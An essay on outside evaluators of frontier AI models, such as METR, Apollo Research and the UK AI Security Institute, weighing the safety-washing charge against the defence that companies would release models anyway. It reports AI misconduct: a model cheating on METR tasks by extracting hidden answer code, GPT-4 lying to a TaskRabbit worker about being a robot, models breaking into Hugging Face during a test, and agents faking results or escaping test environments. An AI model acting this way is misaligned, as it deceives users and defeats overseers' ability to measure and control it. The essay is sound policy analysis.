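# Would AI companies release their models anyway? The counterfactual defence of outside evaluators

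## What outside evaluators do, and what the safety-washing charge says

Frontier companies are the few firms, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their models before release, and since 2023 some have also let outsiders run tests. An outside evaluator is a private or governmental body, separate from the developer, that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety practices. Testing done before the public can use a model is called pre-deployment evaluation.

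Some critics think outside evaluation does harm by making a dangerous business look supervised. Their charge is hard to judge without knowing what evaluators get to see, whom they can tell and what they can stop.

### From the end of training to release

OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6 Sol for release in June 2026. The company decides which outsiders to invite to test a model like this, how early, and how much access to give them. METR (2026), a Californian non-profit that studies what models can do with little human help, got access to both the final version and a "railfree" one through an API, the connection programs use to send requests to a model. OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought (the working text it produces before an answer) and updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk.

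METR used that access to try to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The attempt largely failed. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimated horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours (with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours) if METR excluded those runs. METR endorsed none of these figures. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, but for this it relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

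METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the write-up before METR published it. METR describes an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and says it changed no conclusion because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to mistake the exercise for "robust formal oversight". METR put the same notice at the start of its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so these look like OpenAI's usual terms. For GPT-5, METR sent OpenAI an interim report on 1 August 2025, six days before it published. According to Sato, of METR, the public version left out details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about the interim report, but none of these cuts affected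 the conclusions.

The company then decides whether to release the model, normally alone, though outside findings may inform its decision. Anthropic's account of one release reflects this arrangement: "Informed by the testing described here, we have deployed Claude Opus 4.5". A deployment gate is a condition that a model must meet before release. The gate is weak if the developer sets it, judges whether the model has met it, and can waive it.

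Some gates rest on an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated safety measure, such as a pause, if a model reaches a stated capability. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* that she and her colleagues had worked on this idea since about late 2022 and that Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy built on it. A company can rewrite such a promise but cannot waive a binding rule, which is a legal requirement on development or release.

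When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card that reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, summarises the company's pre-deployment evaluations and compares the new model with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Many readers who come across an outside evaluator's work probably do so in a card like this, published by the developer.

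All of this depends on the company's willingness. The EU's AI Act requires developers of particularly powerful models to safety-test them, but outsiders have mostly got access by agreement. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, July 2026) described this access as still voluntary. Some testers told Axios that they now had days with a model where they used to have weeks, and researchers often had to share a single rate-limited connection with other testers. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, traced these complaints to the fact that companies give access by choice, so "you have to stay on their good side".

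The tests may also come too late. Axios published its article a week after news that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, thinks release "is just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable and misaligned model could do damage during training or internal testing. METR had argued in January 2025 that pre-deployment testing was not an adequate framework for managing AI risk. It now examines companies as well as models. It checks companies' own risk assessments, as in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and in March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems. This work is close to that of an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a company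 with nearly the same access as its employees.

### METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute

Barnes started METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) in 2022 after leaving OpenAI, partly because she thought a neutral third party should be developing evaluations, according to *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* (Henshall, 2024). It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, called ARC Evals, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* is followed by a list of fifteen evaluation reports, twelve of them labelled "Partnership". METR produced the other three without the developer, and needed nobody's permission because they concern models from DeepSeek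 and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models.

Apollo Research tests for dangerous capabilities and also for misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Apollo hopes both to keep such models away from situations where they could do damage and to show decision-makers how serious the problem is. Its published plan assumes that regulations will demand external audits, and will demand action when an audit turns up something worrying. (The plan's critics, in *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, make much of that assumption.)

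The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* justified it partly on the grounds that only a government can run evaluations that touch on national security, since these require very sensitive knowledge. According to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*, its access to models goes back to Britain's summit at Bletchley Park that year, where eleven countries and the leading companies agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* says that it keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can game them, and publishes only a selection of its results.

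The institute is part of the state but is not a regulator, as the trade association techUK (2024) pointed out early on. It warns of possible harm and does not label systems "safe" or "unsafe". In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI itself judges that the science is too young for evaluations to work as certificates. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (May 2024) treated the lack of assurance as a failing and proposed replacing the voluntary approach with statutory powers.

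### How the 2023 pilots came to pass for an audit

In early 2023 OpenAI approached ARC Evals about GPT-4, as part of a wider programme of testing by outside experts before release. Anthropic gave the group early access to Claude. The evaluators wanted to know whether either model could acquire resources and evade human control on its own. Barnes describes their method in *Crash Testing GPT-4*. They gave the model a task, such as using a credit card to set up a server running a copy of itself, watched where it failed, gave it better tools, and tried again. The group had no good way to connect GPT-4 to the internet, so a person carried out its browsing commands by hand. In the episode that drew most attention, GPT-4 sought help with a CAPTCHA from a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

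The group found that the models could manage several of the necessary steps but could not carry out the dangerous activities as a whole. Barnes wrote at the time that the testing was "insufficient for many reasons", though in the same post she described ARC as partnering with leading labs "as a third-party evaluator". *ARC Evals new report*, Barnes's summary of a later report, mentions "public partnerships" with Anthropic and OpenAI "to evaluate their AI systems".

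It is easy to see why people took this work for an audit. In June 2023, an interviewer for *Crash Testing GPT-4* asked Barnes at what threshold she might tell a company that it could not release a model. She replied that her group was still thinking about how this would work. Nearly a year later, Stein-Perlman (2024) reported in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* that many people in AI safety believed METR had continuing access to models before release. As far as he could tell, METR had had no special access since the first half of 2023. He could find only one recent case of a company giving an evaluator access before release, and in that case Google DeepMind had shared little with UK AISI.

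By then METR had begun to correct the impression. Chris Painter, its policy director, told Henshall in March 2024 that the work was better thought of as research collaboration than as external oversight. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, posted by the end of May 2024, gives the fullest correction. It says that nobody should consider METR to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, and that the exercises were informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or research collaborations. METR did them under non-disclosure agreements and had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was no formal expectation that the findings would affect the decision to release.

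METR also lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on chosen examples, which can bring out abilities that prompting misses), and it did not have access to the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI disclosed both limits in its GPT-4 system card and said that ARC would need to remedy them before it could reach a reliable judgement. Barnes told Filan that she was confused about why there had been so much confusion. The caveats had been public all along, but many well-informed readers still came away with the wrong idea.

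Evaluators' access has widened since GPT-4. METR's list of reports has no entries between March 2023 and August 2024, but from then until September 2026 it has eleven marked as partnerships. METR had access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did not have for GPT-4. It was still bound by a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI still controlled the release.

### What the charge accuses people of

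Safety-washing means making AI development look safer than it is by pointing to safety work that does not constrain it. Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture, made the charge in Henshall's article. He warned that METR and others could be complicit if their tests served to justify continued dangerous development while falling far short of guaranteeing safety. People may use the word to make any of three accusations, and evidence for one often does not support another.

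Critics may mean that the evaluator deceives by presenting tests as stronger than it knows them to be. The public record gives this little support. METR's disclaimer on GPT-5.6 Sol is blunter than most of its critics would have required, and UK AISI says it has no certifying role. Questions about pressure and conflicts of interest are fair. Barnes told Filan that when she left OpenAI she signed a secret agreement not to disparage the company, though she understood that she could still say things that were true and reasonable. She had sold her OpenAI shares by the end of 2023, and METR requires its staff to sell any financial interest in companies that develop the kind of system it tests. A conflict of interest may lead an evaluator to soften its criticism, which is a reason for concern but doesn't show that it lied.

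Or they may mean that a company misuses honest work. Leahy thinks corporations and their lobbyists have an interest in exaggerating very early scientific results. A company could quote a favourable finding without its caveats, or advertise that independent experts had tested the model and leave customers to draw their own conclusions. Even a careful evaluator can't rule this out, because the company writes its own publicity.

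Finally, the public may misread the work without anyone encouraging it to. The 2023 pilots are the clearest example. Negative results can also be misread, because failing to find a dangerous ability does not show that the model lacks it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats this inability to establish an upper limit on what a model can do as a fundamental limitation of current methods. The GPT-5.6 Sol report could mislead in a similar way, since a reader who took away only METR's broadly reassuring conclusion would not know that its main measurement had failed.

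The dispute over outside evaluators is mostly about the misuse and misreading of their work. Either can do harm by making a release, or the voluntary rules around it, look more trustworthy than the evidence warrants, even when the evaluator is entirely honest.

The main defence of the evaluators rests on a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen without outside scrutiny. Defenders argue that frontier companies would release their models anyway, so scrutiny gives governments and the public information they would otherwise lack, while giving the companies little unearned legitimacy.

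Critics answer that scrutiny can change how a release looks even when it does not change whether the release happens. They argue that an independent tester makes a weak deployment gate look adequate, which reduces the pressure on companies and legislators to replace it with a stronger one.

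## The defence: release is coming anyway, so scrutiny adds information

Defenders of outside evaluation argue that a frontier company will release its finished model whether or not outsiders test it. If outsiders do test it and tell people what they found, the public has more information. Otherwise, everyone outside the company has to rely on what it chose to disclose, at least until users start finding things out for themselves. If the release really would happen either way, outside testing looks better than none, unless the testing does some harm of its own.

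Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The company will release the model whether or not an outside evaluator tests it.
2. The evaluator learns something that people outside the company would not otherwise know.
3. The finding reaches people who can use it, such as officials, legislators or other researchers.
4. The legitimating cost, meaning the harm scrutiny does by lending a release or the voluntary rules unearned trust, is small compared with the good the finding does.

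If all four hold, outside scrutiny does more good than harm.

This argument is reconstructed from parts that Apollo Research and METR have each published. Neither has put them together in this order, and neither says outright, when explaining its own purpose, that companies would release their models regardless.

The first premise is that the company would release the model with or without the evaluation. If so, any damage from a dangerous model would happen anyway, and the evaluator doesn't have to answer for a share of it. But this premise gives no reason to evaluate the model, since it would be just as true if the evaluator did nothing. The benefit depends on both the second and third premises, because an evaluation helps people outside the company only if it finds something new and they learn what it found. The fourth premise is that the harm doesn't outweigh this benefit.

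### Why defenders treat the release as settled

Apollo Research comes close to the first premise in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), where it observes that auditors can make only non-binding recommendations and that the companies ultimately decide whether to act on them. But a company with the power to release a model despite a warning might still choose to heed the warning.

Barnes gave a reason to think that it often won't. In 2025 she said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that once a company has put an enormous amount of money into a model, it is hard not to use it, especially internally. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, estimated that training a leading model costs something like $100 million or more. He doubted that any company would delete the result and train it again a year later, when its safeguards were ready. Barnes proposed doing the assessment before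 a big training run. The company would look at how close its existing models are to dangerous thresholds, and which safeguards it will have by when. It might train an intermediate model first and test that.

If she is right, the first premise is much more plausible for some tests than for others. An evaluator who arrives in the last two weeks before a launch is testing a model whose release the company has already spent heavily on. One who arrives before training might have more influence, so a defender can't assume that the outcome is fixed at that stage too.

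There is some historical support for the premise that companies would release their models anyway. In the period covered by *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, companies mostly released models without first giving outsiders special access, so they didn't need an evaluator's approval. It is harder to say whether they would have gone ahead after a bad result.

Some of the evaluators' harshest critics also accept that companies would release their models anyway. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* claims that no external evaluation has ever led to a company's model being blocked, postponed or constrained before deployment. The critic concludes that the work isn't worth much, but a defender can use the same claim to argue that evaluators bear no responsibility for the releases.

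Some supporters of evaluation would reject the premise that release is coming anyway. They say UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, helped persuade the company not to release it publicly at first. If they are right, their case for evaluators is stronger than the counterfactual defence, but it is a different case because it depends on scrutiny changing what companies do.

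### Who learns something, and what they can do with it

The second premise, that scrutiny adds information, probably holds for people outside the company rather than for the company itself. Wiblin asked Barnes whether the companies already knew what METR had found about how well their models could do AI research, and she said that was basically METR's impression. She was concerned that this knowledge sits "only in the labs" by default. Companies will happily show it to investors and potential hires, while legislators and the public don't see it. She thinks keeping quiet about what models can do is a poor safety strategy, because anyone who puts in the effort may discover it anyway.

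On this view, an evaluator passes knowledge from people who have it to people who don't. This is more modest than discovering a danger nobody suspected, but it is enough for the defence.

Barnes herself raised a complication for the counterfactual defence, which she called a bit of a hot take. Releasing a model also lets people outside the company learn about it. Outside experts can experiment with it and sound the alarm, and the company can then withdraw it, unless it has let people download the model. She thought pre-deployment evaluation could even do harm if it delayed a release and the public missed its chance to object before the company built something more capable. Some of what an evaluator learns before release would therefore have come out shortly afterwards anyway. The evaluator's lasting contribution is what it learns about things ordinary users can't see, such as a version of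 the model without its safeguards, or a model the company keeps to itself.

Barnes says METR exists so that an AI catastrophe doesn't take the world by surprise, a purpose that concerns preparation more than any particular release. METR therefore keeps trying to determine how dangerous current and near-future systems are, and does the research it needs to continue doing so. She says it should be boring and neutral about this, and aim to explain rather than persuade. She also thinks it is good in itself to have an independent expert organisation that can advise the world and act as a counterweight to the companies.

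Barnes has given some examples of how this might help. Political willingness to act may become much higher, and METR could then help make the response better informed. Its reviewers may find problems in a company's safeguards that the company missed. When a model does something alarming, METR can make it more likely that the incident becomes public and that somebody analyses it properly. Barnes thinks this has been roughly the plan all along, though she acknowledges that she may once have emphasised if-then commitments more.

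METR describes its mission in similar terms, as publishing evidence "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes". It says people could lose control of AI without anyone wanting to, either because decision-makers don't see the danger coming or because some see it and fail to coordinate. Events could then move too fast for a response, so METR wants evidence-backed early warnings and ways to verify what developers are doing to reduce the risk.

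Most of this can work even if the evaluator never delays a launch. The benefit comes later, perhaps in a crisis, and depends on someone having done the dull work beforehand. Wiblin suggested to Barnes that societies do little about approaching crises and then react intensely once they arrive. She agreed, but had some sympathy for the officials involved, because everybody who visits them exaggerates the seriousness of their own cause, and an official without technical knowledge can't easily tell who is right. A source known for not exaggerating could be very useful to such an official.

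Barnes also thinks that having tests ready makes laws easier to pass. Her example was SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required some evaluations and made companies set out a case for the safety of their models. The governor vetoed it. Opponents had said that the evaluations didn't really exist yet and that the requirements might grow into something much more costly. Barnes argued that a clear precedent would have weakened both objections, because the bill's supporters could have pointed to a company that had already met the requirements and said what it cost. Wiblin disagreed, saying that the final bill asked for a bare minimum and failed for the usual reason that rich and well-connected companies didn't want it. Barnes then softened her claim, saying only that a precedent would help at the margin. Readers who replied to *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argued similarly that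 legislators find it easier to make an existing practice compulsory than to invent one.

METR's findings do reach governments. On 30 September 2026, METR published written testimony to the US Senate by Chris Painter, now its president, on the Hugging Face break-in and wider patterns in the risks from AI agents. Two weeks earlier, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, METR's Ajeya Cotra was due to brief senators from both parties alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR had documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review the investigations of the worst ones. It also has a small contract to advise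 the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes each of its main lines of research as informing both how governments track risk and how companies manage it.

The third premise is reasonably well supported when it comes to delivering the information, but it is harder to show that the information gets used. A senator can hear an excellent briefing and do nothing, and some campaigners now doubt that a test result alone will ever change a legislator's position. One reply is that evaluations have uses beyond advocacy, because experts need the results to understand current AI capabilities. Someone designing safeguards for an AI agent, for example, has to know roughly what the agent could do if it tried.

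Even *Measuring is not enough anymore* (2026), an essay by someone who wrote one of METR's test tasks and now regrets some of that work, concedes that estimates of time horizon help safety researchers judge what a system can do and plan their next months of work. But the essay also raises a question about the third premise, because the people who can use a finding may not be the people one would want to have it. In January 2026, partners at Sequoia, a venture capital firm, cited METR's time-horizon graph as the exponential trend to bet on. The essay argues that such information is currently more useful to investors and AI companies than to the public, and that a forecast of steady progress can become a target that the industry works to meet, as Moore's law did for chips.

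Barnes had already answered a version of this in the 80,000 Hours interview. She thinks it's a little prideful to suppose that a team of about ten researchers could noticeably speed up companies worth billions. She also argues that even if publishing did bring dangerous capabilities forward, it could still be worthwhile if it brought safety research and legislation forward by more. That second answer is reasonable, but nobody has measured whether publishing has that effect. The essay objects mainly to the graph. It praises most of METR's other work and concedes that governments seem to be learning from METR's evidence. Its objection is weaker against testing a particular model before release, because such a test is more likely to find a specific flaw than a trend for investors to extrapolate.

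### Apollo's plan asks for more than the defence does

Apollo's account of how auditing might reduce risk is broader than the counterfactual defence and in one respect conflicts with it. Apollo wanted audits of training plans, deployment decisions, security and governance, as well as tests of the models. It hoped these tests would keep dangerous models out of situations where they could do damage, and thought they would be worthwhile even if they caught only some of those models. Repeated testing would also show researchers which alignment techniques fail while there was still time to try again. These benefits depend on scrutiny changing what companies do, which the defence's first premise rules out, at least for the release.

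Apollo also hopes to show decision-makers how serious the problem is, which fits the defence better. For instance, a demonstration of superhuman hacking ability might lead them to propose compulsory safety measures or a general slowdown.

Apollo listed eight assumptions and said that, if they proved wrong, auditing might not be a good use of people's time, or would have to change a lot. The first two are the legal ones, that regulations will require outside audits and then action on worrying results. The rest are mostly technical or practical:

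- Researchers can make progress on alignment by working with current kinds of AI system.
- Audits don't become prohibitively expensive.
- Developers can contain a model safely before anyone audits it.
- Only a handful of organisations can build the most powerful systems.
- Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, makes progress.
- Developers don't train their models to pass the audits.

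Apollo wrote of the second assumption that if auditors' recommendations don't lead to interventions that improve safety, "there is not much point in doing audits". That is hard to reconcile with the counterfactual defence, which holds that audits are worth doing even when companies can ignore them. The two positions are compatible if the defence covers only an interim period, in which evaluators practise their methods and gather evidence while they wait for legislation. It then matters a great deal how long that period lasts and whether the evaluators' work shortens or prolongs it.

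*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* flatly denies that the first two assumptions hold: "There is no such regulation." Readers objected that this went too far, citing the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. One pointed out that the code of practice under the EU Act calls for external evaluations. They have a point about the first assumption, but none of them named a law that compels a company to take a particular step when an outside evaluator reports a danger, as the second assumption requires.

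Apollo also addressed the fourth premise. It acknowledged that audits could do net harm by creating false confidence, whether through honest misreading or safety-washing. It added that a company might neglect its own safety work because it relied on auditors to catch problems, or use them as a legal shield after an accident. Apollo thought that careful communication and better methods could minimise false confidence, and that auditing would then be strongly positive. It may be right, but it made this prediction in 2023, when AI auditing barely existed as a profession.

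Apollo counts among the benefits of auditing that it makes investment in AI less risky and increases public trust, so that more people use the technology. Critics have paid too little attention to this claim. They would call it the legitimating effect and count it as a harm. Apollo is describing audits that work, and trust in a sound product is not a bad thing. But an audit that doesn't work may well increase trust too, and the public would then be reassured without being any safer.

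Scrutiny can also frighten people. Apollo thought that auditing companies would in itself signal that the technology is potentially dangerous. Evaluators can also give much more direct warnings. Haggstrom (2026), in *The situation we are in*, reproduces a public statement that Barnes made in May 2026 for anyone who assumed that experts must have AI under control. Speaking as an expert, she wrote that "we are *not* on top of it". She thought developers were probably on course to build systems capable of causing human extinction, quite possibly within a few years, and that any reasonable civilisation would be going much more slowly. Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who has long given similar warnings, thought that hers carried far more weight because she could see directly what the companies are doing.

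The statement is slightly at odds with the aim of explaining rather than persuading. But it shows that closeness to the companies can give authority to warnings as well as reassurances, so the fourth premise has to be about the balance between the two.

### The argument with invented numbers

A simple formula keeps these effects apart:

Net value = I + sH − qR

I is the harm people avoid because the evaluator's findings help them prepare. The chance that scrutiny stops, delays or improves a dangerous release is s, and H is the harm avoided when it does. The net fall in the chance of a binding rule is q, which is the fall from reassurance minus any rise from alarm. If scrutiny cuts the chance of a rule from 30% to 28%, q is 2 percentage points. R is the value of having that rule.

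The numbers in this example are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary. Suppose an evaluator has a 40% chance of learning something new, a new finding has a 25% chance of reaching someone who acts on it, and the action avoids 20 units of harm. Multiplying these gives I = 2. Because the probabilities in the second and third premises are multiplied, poor access that halves the evaluator's chance of learning anything also halves I, here from 2 to 1, however good its contacts in government are.

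Suppose that a binding rule would be worth 100 units, and that the company would release the same model in the same condition regardless, so that s = 0. The net value of scrutiny is then 2 − 100q, so it breaks even at q = 2% and does harm above that. If scrutiny instead has a 1% chance of avoiding 100 units of harm by changing a dangerous release, its value rises by one unit and it breaks even at q = 3%. In general, scrutiny breaks even at q = (I + sH) / R.

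| Invented case | I | s | H | R | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release unaffected | 2 | 0 | any | 100 | 2% |
| Small chance of changing the release | 2 | 1% | 100 | 100 | 3% |
| Evaluator half as likely to learn anything | 1 | 0 | any | 100 | 1% |
| Rule worth ten times as much | 2 | 0 | any | 1,000 | 0.2% |

The last row should worry a defender most. A binding rule would apply to every company it covered and to future models, so someone who expects a lot from it will put R far above I. A legitimating effect too small to detect could then outweigh a useful finding. Someone who thinks any law is likely to be weak or badly drafted will put R much lower and can tolerate more reassurance. Two people who agree about everything an evaluator did may therefore disagree about whether it should have done it, purely because they expect different things from legislation.

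A fair comparison must also count harms and benefits over the same scope, either one report or the whole practice of outside evaluation. A single report on a single model can hardly lower the odds of a national law by two percentage points. Years of outside evaluation might, but a critic who counts that harm must also count the benefits of all the findings from those years. Likewise, a defender can't fairly weigh the whole practice's benefits against the harms of one report.

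The last term becomes a benefit if warnings raise the chance of a rule by more than reassurance lowers it. If reassurance lowers the chance by one percentage point and warnings raise it by three, q is −2%, and the net value in the first case rises from 2 to 4. But if officials use a finding only to pass the rule, its value belongs in the last term, and including it in I as well would count the same benefit twice.

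The other terms can change sign too. If *Measuring is not enough anymore* is right about who benefits from capability forecasts, I could be negative for that kind of work. The value of s would be negative if a hesitant company released a dangerous model because it could put a respectable evaluator's name on it. Barnes's worry about delayed releases implies that H is smaller than it looks, or even negative, when the delay denies outside experts access to a model that the company keeps using internally.

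### What "they would release anyway" settles

Saying "they would release anyway" means setting s to zero in the formula. The evaluator then bears no blame for the release, because staying away would not have prevented it, but it also gets no credit for making the release safer, because the defence assumes that the launch would have gone ahead unchanged. If METR finds a weakness in a company's safeguards and the company fixes it before launch, the release has changed and s was above zero. In the invented example, that possibility is worth one unit, which raises the break-even point from 2% to 3%.

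Defenders may well prefer to claim the credit, since Barnes hopes METR will, among other things, find what companies have missed. To do so, they need evidence that scrutiny changes releases, and they have to accept that it might sometimes make a release worse.

Knowing that release is coming anyway also doesn't help us estimate q. An evaluator could have no influence on whether a company launches a model but some influence on whether a legislature passes a law next year. With s = 0, I = 2 and R = 100, a q of 5% gives a net value of −3, although the evaluator did nothing to bring about the release. A critic can therefore accept that the company would have released the model anyway and still think the evaluator should not have taken part. To answer that critic, a defender has to show that scrutiny does little to weaken demand for binding rules, or that it strengthens that demand, and evidence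 of companies' determination to release can't show either.

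## The critics' reply: scrutiny makes weak release conditions look adequate

Critics of outside evaluation worry most about its effect on people outside the companies. A legislator who hears that respected outsiders test each new model may conclude that someone is already dealing with the problem, and lose interest in a law that could stop a release.

The fullest statement of this case is *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, a 2026 essay by Gabriel Alfour, an adviser to ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to ControlAI's profile *Gabriel Alfour*, he helped to found the group and co-founded Conjecture with Connor Leahy, who warned in 2024 that METR could be complicit in dangerous development. Alfour's essay ends by recommending ControlAI to people who now fund evaluations. These ties are relevant,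 though they don't make him wrong, because part of his case concerns who the evaluators' friends and former colleagues are.

He is also pessimistic about where AI is heading. When the host of the Clearer Thinking podcast asked him in July 2025 whether AI was going to ruin everything, he said the most likely answer was yes. Someone who believes this will judge a safety project by whether it helps prevent superintelligence, and won't give it much credit for improving knowledge of each model along the way.

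### Tests without a law behind them

Alfour argues first that evaluations matter only if the law requires somebody to act on the results. Apollo said roughly this about its own plan, and he extends the point to METR and UK AISI. METR says it wants to enable good decisions about AI development, and UK AISI says its work informs policy and supplies tools for regulation. On his reading, all three depend on other people making it illegal to deploy a dangerous system, and on the danger staying contained until deployment. Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, no longer assumes that it will. Alfour thinks the evaluators' work is worth little until a law bans dangerous capabilities, and that it draws effort away from passing such a law.

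One of the readers who pointed to existing AI laws thought evaluators had often been instrumental in getting them passed, but gave no example.

Another reader called this a chicken-and-egg problem, because workable tests have to exist before a law can require them. Legislators could instead create an authority with broad powers, like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and let it settle the details later. But that takes more political will, and the authority might become a bureaucracy that achieves very little.

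This reply seems to defeat the claim that evaluations are worthless without a law, because preparing for a law can be useful before it exists. It is much weaker against the claim that evaluations draw effort away from legislation. The same reader felt that something was off in the relationship between evaluators and companies, and sketched an argument that Alfour could have made. In that argument, evaluators need a culture of getting along with the companies, which might spread to the people around them and make serious regulation less likely. The reader thought the essay hadn't made this connection, which is fair, because Alfour asserts that evaluators displaced campaigning without explaining how.

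A working test also does not determine which result should stop a release. *The Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) considers where describing AI evaluation in terms of standards helps and where it obscures important policy decisions. One such decision is how much risk the public should accept, and evaluators could improve their methods for years without bringing legislators closer to making it.

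### Who has to prove what

Alfour's argument about the burden of proof is better. In 2023, leading AI experts publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. They disagree widely about how likely this is, when it might happen and how to make advanced AI safe. Alfour thinks that reasonable disagreement among experts about whether a research programme might kill everyone is enough reason to interrupt it, and that a company that wants to continue should have to prove beyond any doubt that its research won't.

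He says outside evaluation reverses this. The company may carry on unless someone shows that a particular model is dangerous, and charities and government bodies have to look for that proof. UK AISI accepts that its tests can't establish that a model is safe. So if it finds no danger, the company can proceed without anyone having shown that it is safe to do so.

METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol failed. Under Alfour's rule, OpenAI couldn't have released the model without producing a sound measurement. As things stand, OpenAI didn't need one to release it.

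One fairly sympathetic reader answered that evaluators did not put the burden on the public. In common-law countries, an activity is lawful until people who want to restrict it persuade legislators to do so. The reader gave the example of American drug regulation, where the FDA can make manufacturers prove that a drug is safe and effective before they sell it. The FDA gained that power only after a disaster caused a public outcry, and the change built on earlier laws. The reader hoped evaluators could help AI regulation go through the same stages much faster.

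Politicians have asked for evidence without prompting from evaluators. When California was considering its AI safety bill, Governor Gavin Newsom and several of the state's members of Congress argued that regulation should rest on empirical evidence, and objected that there was little evidence of the catastrophic harms the bill addressed. Without evaluators, they would presumably have said the same thing, with even less evidence to answer them.

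But the drug example also helps Alfour. It took a disaster to persuade the public, and he is worried about a disaster that might leave no survivors. Waiting for evidence can also be self-defeating when companies hold most of it and only a law would make them share it. The reader is right about who bears the burden in law today, but Alfour's claim is about who ought to bear it, and evaluators could support that claim in public while still running their tests. His complaint is strongest against an evaluator who treats the present arrangement as reasonable.

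Another critic argues that evaluators face a dilemma when they try to bring out a model's abilities. If they make only a modest effort, they may miss a dangerous ability and create unwarranted confidence. If they make a serious effort in public, they do competitive development work that the industry can use. UK AISI partly avoids the second problem by keeping its methods confidential, but that makes it harder for outsiders to check whether its effort was serious.

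### What people infer from silence

In Alfour's experience, people take the evaluators' silence about extinction as neutral confirmation that the situation isn't urgent. He searched their websites for "extinction" on Google and found no results for UK AISI, two for METR and one for Apollo. He thinks this silence makes evaluation a comfortable career for people who privately fear extinction but don't want to say so.

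The searches are weak evidence because they show which words the evaluators use, while his claim is about what other people conclude. He offers only his own conversations as evidence of that. The charge has also fit METR poorly since Barnes's public warning in May 2026, though it fits UK AISI better. A government institute may have good reasons to avoid dramatic language, but an official could still take its restraint to mean that it isn't worried.

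A reader of the essay raised an objection that applies even to evaluators who speak accurately and often. An evaluator might truthfully tell someone who knows little about AI that a certain model can't yet cause a certain catastrophe. This could make the listener more complacent, and they may later wish that someone had pushed them to take AI seriously. The reader suggested that it might be more cooperative to share mainly alarming information, but admitted that this kind of reasoning was not a solid basis for decisions.

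An evaluator that followed that suggestion would soon stop being useful, because once officials learned that METR published only frightening results, they would discount all of them, including the ones that should frighten them. It would be better to put the warning beside the result. One critic of if-then commitments asked for something like this when Holden Karnofsky was promoting the idea, which he had helped to develop. Karnofsky had written that the world would pause AI now if it were all up to him. The critic wanted a statement like that at the top of ARC Evals' post about such commitments, so that readers wouldn't confuse a company's voluntary promise with the policy governments should adopt. This would have little downside for an evaluator, except perhaps the loss of some goodwill at the companies.

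### Dependence on access, and shared staff

Alfour thinks that evaluators who depend on companies for access can't be independent of them. He says insiders have told him they would lose their access if they publicly said or did anything against the companies. He considers evaluators subordinates who do the companies' testing for free and help with their publicity, although they present themselves as independent and list the companies as "partners".

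Alfour also objects to the movement of staff between evaluators and AI companies. Barnes worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI, and two of the institute's research leaders have led teams at frontier companies or Oxford. Two of Apollo's co-founders left for Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inner workings of AI models and also wants to design new ones. Alfour accepts a few senior people with industry experience, but he objects to the overall pattern because evaluators who share the companies' culture may test for the same things and miss the same problems. Evaluators who hope to work at a company, or have friends there, also have a reason to go easy on it.

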